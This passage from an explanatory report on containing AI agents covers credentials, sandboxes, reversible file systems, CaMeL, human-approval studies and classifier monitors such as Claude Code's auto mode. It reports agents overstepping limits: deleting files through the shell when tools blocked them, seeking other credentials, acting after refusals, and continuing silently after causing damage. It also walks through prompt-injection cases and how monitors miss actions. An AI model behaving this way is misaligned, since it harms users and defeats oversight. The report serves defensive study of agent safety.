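| Two-day delay before each payment | nothing if the owner cancels in time; otherwise no change |

Under least privilege, the owner gives the assistant its own credentials instead of her passwords. The payment key works only on her current account, and the mail credential opens only a folder where her mail service puts copies of her bills. Even read-only access to the whole mailbox would be too much, because her broker sends password-reset links there.

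These credentials offer little protection if the assistant runs on a laptop whose browser has saved her bank login. An agent that runs into an obstacle may look for other credentials, as one of OpenAI's models did when it couldn't find a company's earnings figures. In a sandbox, the operating system lets the assistant see a folder of bills but none of the owner's other files, so it can't find saved passwords.

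Suppose an assistant gets a new access key every Friday, and each key expires after an hour. Someone who steals a key on Saturday can't use it, but the expiry gives no protection from a faulty assistant, because the assistant gets a new key the following Friday.

The bank keeps the list of permitted payees, or allowlist, and refuses payments to anyone else. A network allowlist restricts connections in the same way. If the sandbox lets the assistant reach only the bank's payment service and the mail folder, a hidden instruction to upload her statements to a website fails. The assistant could still leak a little through a permitted connection by writing private details into a payment's reference field.

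The spending limit has to cover total spending as well as single payments. With a limit of $1,500 per payment and no monthly limit, six payments would empty the current account. The limit also has to be enforced by something other than the assistant, because if the assistant keeps its own running total, the limit is only another instruction it could fail to follow.

Governments now recommend most of these measures. Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) on 30 April 2026 (NSA, 2026). It advises organisations to give each agent its own identity, restrict it to approved tools, replace permanent keys with ones that expire when the job is complete, and check authorisation at every request.

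One of its imagined cases resembles the bill-paying assistant on a larger scale. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent did everything. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", because someone with little authority uses it to exercise authority they lack. If the company used separate agents to read invoices and make payments, with strict checks between them, the minor tool would be much less useful to an attacker.

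The guidance is advice and doesn't measure how much any of these practices reduces harm. It is also stricter than most companies would like, saying that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. An assistant with a household's bank login would break those rules. One with a capped payment key might comply, though most people would consider payments sensitive.

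### How agents damage files

Money is easy to cap because a bank already counts it. Files are harder to cap, and the study by Zhong and colleagues shows why. They collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, covering 13 products. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a public database of software weaknesses. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destruction. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw without showing any impact.

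Among the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, agents overwrote files in 44 per cent, deleted them in 39 per cent and leaked secrets in 17 per cent. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42 per cent. Of the cases with information on whether the user could recover, 40 per cent involved some permanent loss. Of the cases with information on how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 per cent, so an operator can't rely on an agent to report the damage it causes.

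The researchers then sorted all 290 reports by cause, and many reports had more than one. The model was a cause in 168. Sometimes it pursued the wrong goal, and sometimes it pursued the right goal but got a detail wrong. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because an unquoted "~" stands for that directory on the command line. Users contributed to 105 cases, mostly by switching off approval prompts.

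The largest group, 218 reports, involved weak protections in the program around the model. In 77 of them, a rule covered the program's built-in tools but not the command line, so an agent that couldn't delete a file with the built-in tool could run a delete command instead. Some programs filter commands by their wording, but a filter that blocks the usual delete command must also block every other way to delete a file, including a line of Python. Such filters failed in 52 reports.

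The count of 218 probably overstates how often weak protections hurt people, because it includes flaws that nobody had exploited. Programmers also use GitHub to report problems with software, so software faults are likely to be well represented there. The study can't give a rate of damage per task either. But the mechanism is convincing, because a rule about the wording of a command doesn't control what the command does.

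A sandbox directly limits what an agent can affect, but the boundary is hard to place. In 41 reports, the boundary didn't suit the work. Some sandboxes were so tight that they blocked builds and tests, while looser ones still let an agent delete the project files it was working on or leak a password the sandbox shared with it. Sandbox software also has flaws, so a very capable agent may find a way out. More often, users let the agent out themselves. When a command fails inside the sandbox, some products offer to run it again outside, and repeated offers push users to turn the protection off. Of the six leading coding agents the study compared, three left the sandbox off by default, two turned it on by default with this kind of fallback, and one had no sandbox.

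### Making damage reversible

Another way to cap the loss is to let the agent make mistakes and keep them from becoming permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that does this. (YOLO, "you only live once", is the nickname for running an agent without approval prompts.) It has three parts:

- **Staging.** When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees its own version and can go on working. At the end the user looks at a list of changes and decides whether to apply them. The agent can't make that decision.
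- **Snapshots.** After each command, YoloFS saves the current state and shows the agent which files changed. If a command to tidy up has deleted the source code, the agent can return to the state before it and try something else.
- **Permissions during the task.** Nobody can undo the reading of a password. When a command tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user about that particular file.

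For the first test, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly destroyed something. One command that was supposed to check the code for errors, for example, deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3 it judged the changes normal, but they were still only staged, so the user could have rejected them. On 112 ordinary tasks, the agent succeeded 99 per cent of the time with YoloFS and 98 per cent without it, and the average number of interruptions per task was 0.4 with YoloFS, down from 0.9.

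These results are promising, but they come from an easy setting. The projects in the first test had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to notice. A program answered the permission prompts, and no real users reviewed the staged changes. In the 3 cases that the agent missed, preventing the harm depended on a person noticing a harmful change that looked deliberate, which gets harder as the number of changed files grows.

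An agent's damage can be undone only if the agent can't also destroy the backups or history needed to undo it. Programmers often rely on Git to record past versions of a project, but Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete, and it doesn't track files outside the project. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because the same agent could reach both. The allied guidance applies this principle to logs, advising operators to keep agents where they can't write to them.

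Payments need a different method, since a completed bank transfer is hard to reverse. The bank can hold each payment for two days and notify the owner, who can cancel it. If she ignores the notice, her maximum loss is unchanged. The delay causes little trouble for bills, which arrive weeks before they are due, but it would make an agent useless for trading shares or for blocking a break-in on a company's network.

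### Keeping a stranger's text out of the plan

Anyone who can send the assistant a bill can attempt a prompt injection. CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, prevents text in the bill from choosing what the assistant does. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to pay this month's electricity bill:

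1. A planning model reads her request but never the email. It writes a short program that finds the latest electricity bill, gets the amount, and pays that amount to the company's saved account.
2. A reading model reads the email and returns the amount. It has no tools, so hidden instructions can't make it send or pay anything.
3. An interpreter runs the program line by line. It labels each value with where it came from and who may see it, and anything calculated from that value inherits the label.
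4. Before each action, the interpreter compares the labels with a set of rules. One rule might accept an amount that came from an email but insist that the account number come from the owner's saved list.

An email that tells the assistant to forward last year's statements has no effect, because no line of the plan forwards anything. If the plan took the account number from the email, a fraudster could try to redirect the payment without adding a step, but the labels and the rule in step 4 block that. The fraudster can still inflate the amount, so the assistant also needs the bank's spending limit.

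CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in AgentDojo with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without the defence. That is a modest loss for tasks that the planning model can lay out in advance. The design is poorly suited to tasks such as "do whatever the landlord's letter asks", where the next step depends on text that CaMeL keeps away from the planning model.

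Agents that work by clicking on a screen have the same difficulty, since they normally look at each screen before choosing the next click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a complete plan beforehand, with branches for what the screen might show. Their agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer tasks. An attacker could still steer the agent into the wrong branch by changing what appeared on the screen.

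CaMeL's guarantees depend on how good its rules are, and someone has to write rules for every tool. The guarantees also cover only prompt injection. If the planning model misreads an honest request and writes a harmful plan, the interpreter will carry it out unless the plan breaks a rule.

### What remains inside the limits

An agent can overreach without exceeding its permissions. The allied guidance gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file on a company's computers. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which an investigator would need after a break-in. Narrower access would help here, since installing an update doesn't require permission to delete logs, but it wouldn't help if the agent's job were to manage those logs.

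Permitted steps can also combine to allow something nobody intended. Suppose the bill-paying assistant can pay anyone on a list of payees. The owner gets tired of adding new companies by hand, so she lets the assistant update the list. Each permission sounds reasonable, but together they let the assistant pay anyone. The guidance prohibits agents from changing their own privileges, but an operator has to notice that an assistant does this when it edits the payee list.

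The more useful an assistant is, the more access it needs. Goldman describes a consultant whose agent got his clothes to the dry cleaner. It emailed the cleaner, agreed a time, watched the doorbell camera to confirm the pickup and told him when it was done. Even under least privilege, the agent would need the mailbox and the camera, and with those two it could tell when the house is empty. Nobody could have listed the exact permissions beforehand, because the agent worked out the arrangements as it went. People also tend to turn off limits that are too rigid. One person in the study by Zhong and colleagues turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

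A spending limit doesn't cap the harm from something the assistant fails to do. If an assistant that can spend only $2,500 a month fails to pay the home insurance and the house burns down, the owner could lose $400,000. A tighter limit can make a missed payment more likely, because a high winter heating bill may use up the month's allowance before the insurance is due.

A spending limit on each assistant does not keep the total loss small if a million households' assistants share the same fault. At $2,500 each, they could misdirect $2.5 billion in a month. Restricting payments to a list of known companies helps more in this case, because an electricity company that has been overpaid can return the money. Most of the loss would then be temporary, although recovering it would take a very large amount of administrative work, and households that can't manage without the money in the meantime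 could still suffer lasting harm.

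## Does asking a person for approval work?

An agent can do harm even within its access limits, so many products also make it ask for approval. The program around the model pauses before an action, shows the user the proposed action, and waits for a yes or no. This safeguard depends on the user's judgment, and in one large test people refused only about one in seven dangerous commands.

### Ways of asking

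Suppose the household's bill-paying assistant asks its owner for approval before every action, including opening an email, reading a bill and making a payment. This protects her only if she reads the fortieth prompt as carefully as the first, and if each prompt contains enough information for her to judge the action. A coding agent often asks for approval to run technical commands, so its user also has to know what each command does.

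The assistant could instead show her a plan, such as "pay these six bills on Friday". This gives her less to read, in terms she understands. But she has to trust that the assistant will keep to the plan, and that the plan will still make sense after the assistant has read the bills.

A standing rule, such as "always pay the electricity company" or "never delete an email", lets a person decide about a whole class of actions in advance. She can take her time over the rule, but she has to foresee the cases it will cover.

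The assistant could handle routine matters alone and ask for approval only for high-risk actions. The user then gets few prompts and may read them properly. But something other than the user, such as a fixed list or a second model, has to pick out the high-risk actions. If it treats a fraudulent payment as routine, the assistant makes the payment without asking.

### Anthropic's comparison of people and a classifier

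In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most individual and team users of Claude Code to approve each action. By default, a classifier model now judges each proposed action instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change.

Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval had no effect, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's on the same commands:

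| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. If every reviewer caught 13.6 per cent and their mistakes were independent, it would take about fifteen reviewers per command to match the classifier.

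The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier wrongly allowed. If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Adding human review to the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate in this experiment only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers might have checked more carefully if they had seen only a handful of prompts.

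The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many of them. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because even early in a session the testers approved about five dangerous commands in six. Perhaps they didn't understand the commands, or had already got into the habit of clicking "yes" at work.

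Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. The figure is weak evidence for that, because if only one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them, which is more informative because it shows that they clearly read some requests. But they may often reject a plan because they want something done differently, not because they have spotted a danger.

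Anthropic had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. However, users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

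Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it benefits when people let that product run for hours without interruption. The main experiment also calls for caution. Testers might have approved destructive commands because nothing in a test environment is worth protecting, which would make people look more careless than they are. Anthropic also doesn't report what share of harmless actions the classifier would have blocked, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught every harmful action. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the environment was equally artificial throughout.

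### People do better with requests they understand

An independent experiment gives a less bleak picture of human review. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions in plain language. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

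The participants worked under one of three systems:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people had help from a model, which allowed 8 actions by itself and passed 10 to the participant.
- 35 people first wrote standing rules. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

People who judged every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreach, over four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. They had only 18 prompts to read, they could understand all of them, and more than a third of the proposed actions were ones they might want to refuse. The studies differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

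The group with help from a model tested asking only about high-risk actions under nearly ideal conditions. The model sent participants all 7 overreach actions and only 3 legitimate ones for approval, cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10. Yet participants blocked just 53.9 per cent of the overreach, and having fewer prompts did not improve their decisions.

People who wrote standing rules did worst, blocking 97 of 245 overreach actions (about 40 per cent). After statistical adjustment, that was 20 percentage points below the group that judged every action. The gap to the group with help from a model was 14.5 points, but it wasn't statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added 19 of the 35 rule-writers later, without random assignment, but the result was similar in the original randomised sample.

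The rules failed mostly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left them answering prompts again, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the assistant asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. None of the day's tasks required private information, so a "never" rule would have stopped both attempts to read it without interfering with the tasks, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose one. Wanting to decide case by case was reasonable, since participants couldn't know in advance what the tasks would require.

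Even a "never" rule works only if the program correctly identifies the tools the rule covers. Yan also built a classifier that sorts tools by their names and descriptions. It missed 14 per cent of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others.

Some of the approvals were probably sensible. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which went beyond the task but would bother few people. Yan counts any action the assigned task didn't call for as overreach, but a user is free to extend the task. It is more worrying that 17 of the 23 rule-writers whom the assistant asked let it read the private messages.

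Participants reported high control under all three systems, even though the rules let more overreach through, so their sense of control did not reflect how well they were protected.

Professionals may have the same problem. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, with three hours to deliver some work, didn't plan to read anything. These are self-reports from volunteers, who may overstate how careful they are, and the survey didn't test whether anyone caught a dangerous request.

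Still, 76.6 per cent said that they look more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so prompts about those actions are more likely to get attention. Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that treats repeated approval as a preference and then approves similar requests without asking. A user who keeps clicking "yes" may be tired or in a hurry.

### Showing the consequence instead of the command

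Even a careful reader can approve the wrong thing if the approval request leaves out the reason to refuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. Later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the user sees no reason to refuse.

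One experiment compared four versions of the approval screen to see what would help people judge requests. Each of the 80 volunteers saw one version and judged 12 requests, half of them malicious, for 960 decisions in total.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
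| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last version, the user was told that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The user had to decide whether this would break the original instruction.

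Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Also stating the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak because only 20 people saw each version. After adjustment, people who saw the consequence did 7.9 percentage points better than those who saw the full log, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either version. Half the requests in the study were malicious. Real users would see a far smaller share, so they would probably be less alert.

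The better screens take 33 seconds each, twice as long as the short description, so 100 approvals a day would take 55 minutes. Few people would accept that for routine work, but spending 33 seconds to check one large payment is reasonable.

A clear statement of the consequence can also mislead users, because they may not realize when it's incomplete. The statement comes from a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. In a separate test, the monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, and a user would get no warning about one it missed. Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions without a person's approval. In 120 runs with malicious content, one small agent carried out unsafe actions 52 times without this block and 6 times with it.

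### Consent that outlives its context

Meta's agent Muse caused trouble in September 2026 because its user had given it permanent permission in advance. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. During set-up, he could give permission for one occasion or permanently, and he chose "Allow Always", according to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. This allowed Muse to message buyers using a template that contained his pickup address. Robb expected it to check with him before it accepted an offer.

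The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that within a day, the buyer had come to Robb's home late at night and Muse had told him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about any of it. Mint gives the price as $600, while The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own* gives it as 15 Canadian dollars.

Meta said it had found no breach of its privacy controls. That may well be correct, and it shows how little a formal permission can mean. The permission covered sending messages, which can involve answering a question about a keyboard, closing a sale, revealing where someone lives or claiming that he is at home. Robb consented before there was a buyer, an offer or a late-night visit to think about. The buyer hadn't consented to anything, and couldn't tell from the chat that software was writing to him.

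A narrower permission might have covered one listing, set a minimum price, and required Robb to approve the buyer before Muse shared the address. Just telling Muse these limits wouldn't be enough, because for another item it apparently suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, an error Meta acknowledged.

Users should also be able to withdraw permission. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only 6 that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. The five commercial agents they tried in May and June 2026 were generally better at this, but the researchers found no way within Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke its access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but old ones kept it when reopened.

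Some of the products didn't ask when a user would expect them to. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", once created an email draft without asking, then said it had inferred permission from the request. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works in a remote browser, didn't let users set any permissions there. The other commercial agents mostly relied on frequent prompts. Michael and Roesner conclude that users often have to choose between constant interruptions and an automatic reviewer they can't see or control. The companies change these products often, so particular faults may have been fixed since then.

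A refusal can have the opposite problem and lapse too soon. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex eventually stopped asking and tried another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals. A "deny" button doesn't distinguish between "don't open my password file" and the much broader "don't do anything that needs my password".

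### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

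Nothing in this requires an approval prompt before every action. The closest requirement applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Act counts a system as high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as screening job applicants, assessing credit or acting as a safety component in the electricity supply. It also covers AI that is a safety component of some regulated products, including certain machines. An assistant that pays household bills or sells a keyboard would normally fall outside both groups. The duties aren't in force yet. Under a 2026 amendment, they begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

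Much will depend on how strictly regulators read "effectively". Article 14 sets no minimum share of dangerous actions that a human overseer must catch.

### Where approval is worth asking for

Approval makes most sense for a few important decisions that the person can understand. The bill-paying assistant could pay known companies their usual amounts without asking, and ask only about a new payee or an unusually large bill, which might mean two prompts a month. Each prompt could show the consequence: "This sends $480 to a company you have never paid. The account number came from an email." The owner could then phone the company to check. She would have little basis for a decision if the prompt showed only a payment command and a string of digits.

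Yan suggests a short countdown before actions that the user can undo, during which the user can cancel. Users then don't have to make a decision each time, and can save their attention for actions that nobody can reverse.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That seems right, since an engineer who reviews one change to a system she'll have to repair has much more reason to concentrate than a paid tester. But none of these studies tested an expert in that position. A company can test its own staff by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request, as Anthropic did, and counting how many people approve it.

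Approval is a poor main defence when an agent makes dozens of technical requests an hour, or when the danger comes from earlier steps that the approval prompt doesn't show. It doesn't work for actions that have to happen faster than a person can read the request.

Even inattentive reviewers can be useful in large numbers. Suppose a faulty update makes a million assistants ask their owners to approve a payment to the same fraudster, and each owner independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. Most owners would lose money if nobody intervened, but the chance that at least one of the first 100 refuses is over 99 per cent. If that refusal alerts the company that runs the assistants, and the company investigates in time, it can stop most of the remaining payments.

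## Can a second model catch a dangerous action before it happens?

A runtime check can examine every action an agent proposes, and many checks now use a second language model to do so. One example is auto mode, which replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts in August 2026. Anthropic has published auto mode's design and some of its error rates.

### How auto mode decides

In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses this case to show what the check should block. Auto mode sorts every action into one of three groups:

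1. Actions that only read or search go ahead without a check, and so do actions the user has allowed through narrow standing rules. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python command.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and reverse them later.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and the starting of other agents.

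The delete command belongs to the third group. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, then decides whether the user authorised the command. It applies more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion or switching off logs, and a short list of exceptions. Anything the agent chose to do counts as unauthorised unless the user approves it, so a vague request to clean up doesn't cover a mass deletion on a shared server.

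The program withholds the agent's own commentary from the classifier, because a plausible excuse ("the user approved this earlier") could sway the decision. It also withholds whatever the agent's actions returned, such as web pages and file contents, because a prompt injection would arrive there. Anthropic found that including both made the classifier worse at catching overreach. But leaving them out also hides useful information. For example, if the agent looks up a list of running jobs and cancels one, the classifier can't tell whether the list showed that job as the user's.

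The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a single yes or no on whether to block the action, with an instruction to block when in doubt. Most actions pass, but if one is flagged, the model gets the same text again and reasons through it before deciding. The second stage is meant to remove false alarms, and running it only on flagged actions limits the extra computation.

The agent can continue the task after a block. The program tells it why the action was blocked and instructs it to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the session.

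### Why one test found 17 per cent missed and another 81

Anthropic published these error rates at launch:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreach missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17 per cent figure is the most interesting because it comes from agents that actually overreached while trying to help. But it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

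In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

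Anthropic warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous, and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested that weakness. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear stored files. The requests vary in how specific they are, how many things they might cover and how much is at stake. A fixed rule determines what the user authorised in each case. For example, "Cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" covers one job, but the system also contains jobs with very similar names that belong to other tickets or other people.

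The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected something the user hadn't authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81 per cent). It also blocked 22 of the 111 harmless actions (20 per cent). The agent finished 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode, compared with 38 with no check.

Part of the gap between 17 and 81 per cent comes from actions that never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it often edited a file that recorded the jobs or stored items instead. Auto mode let these edits through unexamined because the files were inside the project, and they account for 51 of the 115 misses. In many software projects, editing a project file doesn't cancel anyone's job, so this part of the result applies mainly where such files control live systems.

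But the classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised actions it did examine, or 70 per cent, and blocked 32 per cent of the harmless ones. Here the difference lies in the tasks. Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, and they stress that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's. The withheld text probably matters too. Someone who has to tell one user's job from another's needs the list of jobs, and the classifier doesn't get it. (A language model also graded the actions, and a human who rechecked 50 of them agreed on 44.)

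Auto mode's miss rate therefore depends on how the agent is used. It might be near the lower figure when the agent works on a private copy of some code, but an operator who gives vague instructions to an agent on a shared system, where its jobs are mixed in with other people's, should expect a much higher rate.

In a later test of 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with auto mode on. With it off, only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average. This looks far better than either earlier result, but it provides little evidence of how well the check works, because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks.

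### Why most blocks are false alarms

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the launch error rates hold. A million actions then turn out like this:

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 83 | about 4,000 |
| Allowed | 17 | about 995,900 |

Only 83 of roughly 4,083 blocks, or 2 per cent, stop a dangerous action. Although the false-block rate is tiny, most blocks are false alarms because harmless actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. A person asked to confirm every block would be right to override 49 in 50, and would soon start overriding them without checking. Sending the block back to the agent avoids this, because a false alarm then usually leads to only one retry.

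The number of blocks is a poor sign that a check is working, because some harmless actions are blocked too. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". That may be right, but if a check wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one block.

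With the first stage alone, the million actions in the table would produce about 85,000 false blocks and 7 misses. Adding the second stage removes some 81,000 false blocks but lets through about ten more dangerous actions. If each false block wastes a dollar's worth of time, the second stage is worth adding as long as a missed action does less than about $7,800 of damage on average. A deleted branch probably costs less than that, but damage to a company's live customer records may cost more. A yes-or-no check with one setting treats the two cases alike unless someone writes a special rule.

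### Checks that estimate a risk

To set a blocking threshold that depends on the possible loss, an operator needs a check that gives a probability of harm. The probability has to be calibrated, meaning that about 2 in 100 actions rated at 2 per cent turn out to be harmful. Such checks are still rare. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found only one study among those it reviewed that treated safety as a matter of probability.

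*ProbGuard* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, describes a monitor that learns from recordings of an agent at work. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks some states as unsafe. The program then counts how often each state led to each of the others in the recordings. In the paper's stove example, a robot in the kitchen with the stove off went on to turn it on in 31 of 184 cases, so the program gives that step a probability of 17 per cent.

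From these counts the monitor can work out the chance of trouble many steps ahead. Suppose the stove is on and the robot has left the kitchen. At each step there is a 10 per cent chance of a fire and a 60 per cent chance that the robot comes back and turns the stove off, and otherwise nothing changes. The chance *x* of an eventual fire satisfies

*x* = 0.1 + 0.3*x*,

so *x* is about 14 per cent. If the operator requires a 90 per cent chance of staying safe, the monitor intervenes now, while there is still no fire.

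In tests with simulated household agents, a version of the monitor that prompted the agent to reconsider cut unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent, and the agent still completed 80 per cent of the tasks it otherwise would have. Halting the agent instead cut unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent, but the agent completed fewer tasks. In driving scenarios, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a setting that raised no false alarms.

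The weak point is the choice of facts. If nobody thought to include a child in the kitchen, the monitor gives the same probability with and without one. The method suits a kitchen or a road better than an office agent with hundreds of tools, for which the relevant facts are much harder to list. Rare events are also a problem. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues add a small constant to the count of every possible step, even if it never occurred in the recordings, so the estimated probability of a disaster that has never happened depends mostly on that constant.

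*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the hand-picked list. It trains a small neural network to keep a running summary of the task and predict how a proposed action would change it. From the predicted summary, it calculates one score for harm from the action itself and another for risk that has been building up over several steps, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link.

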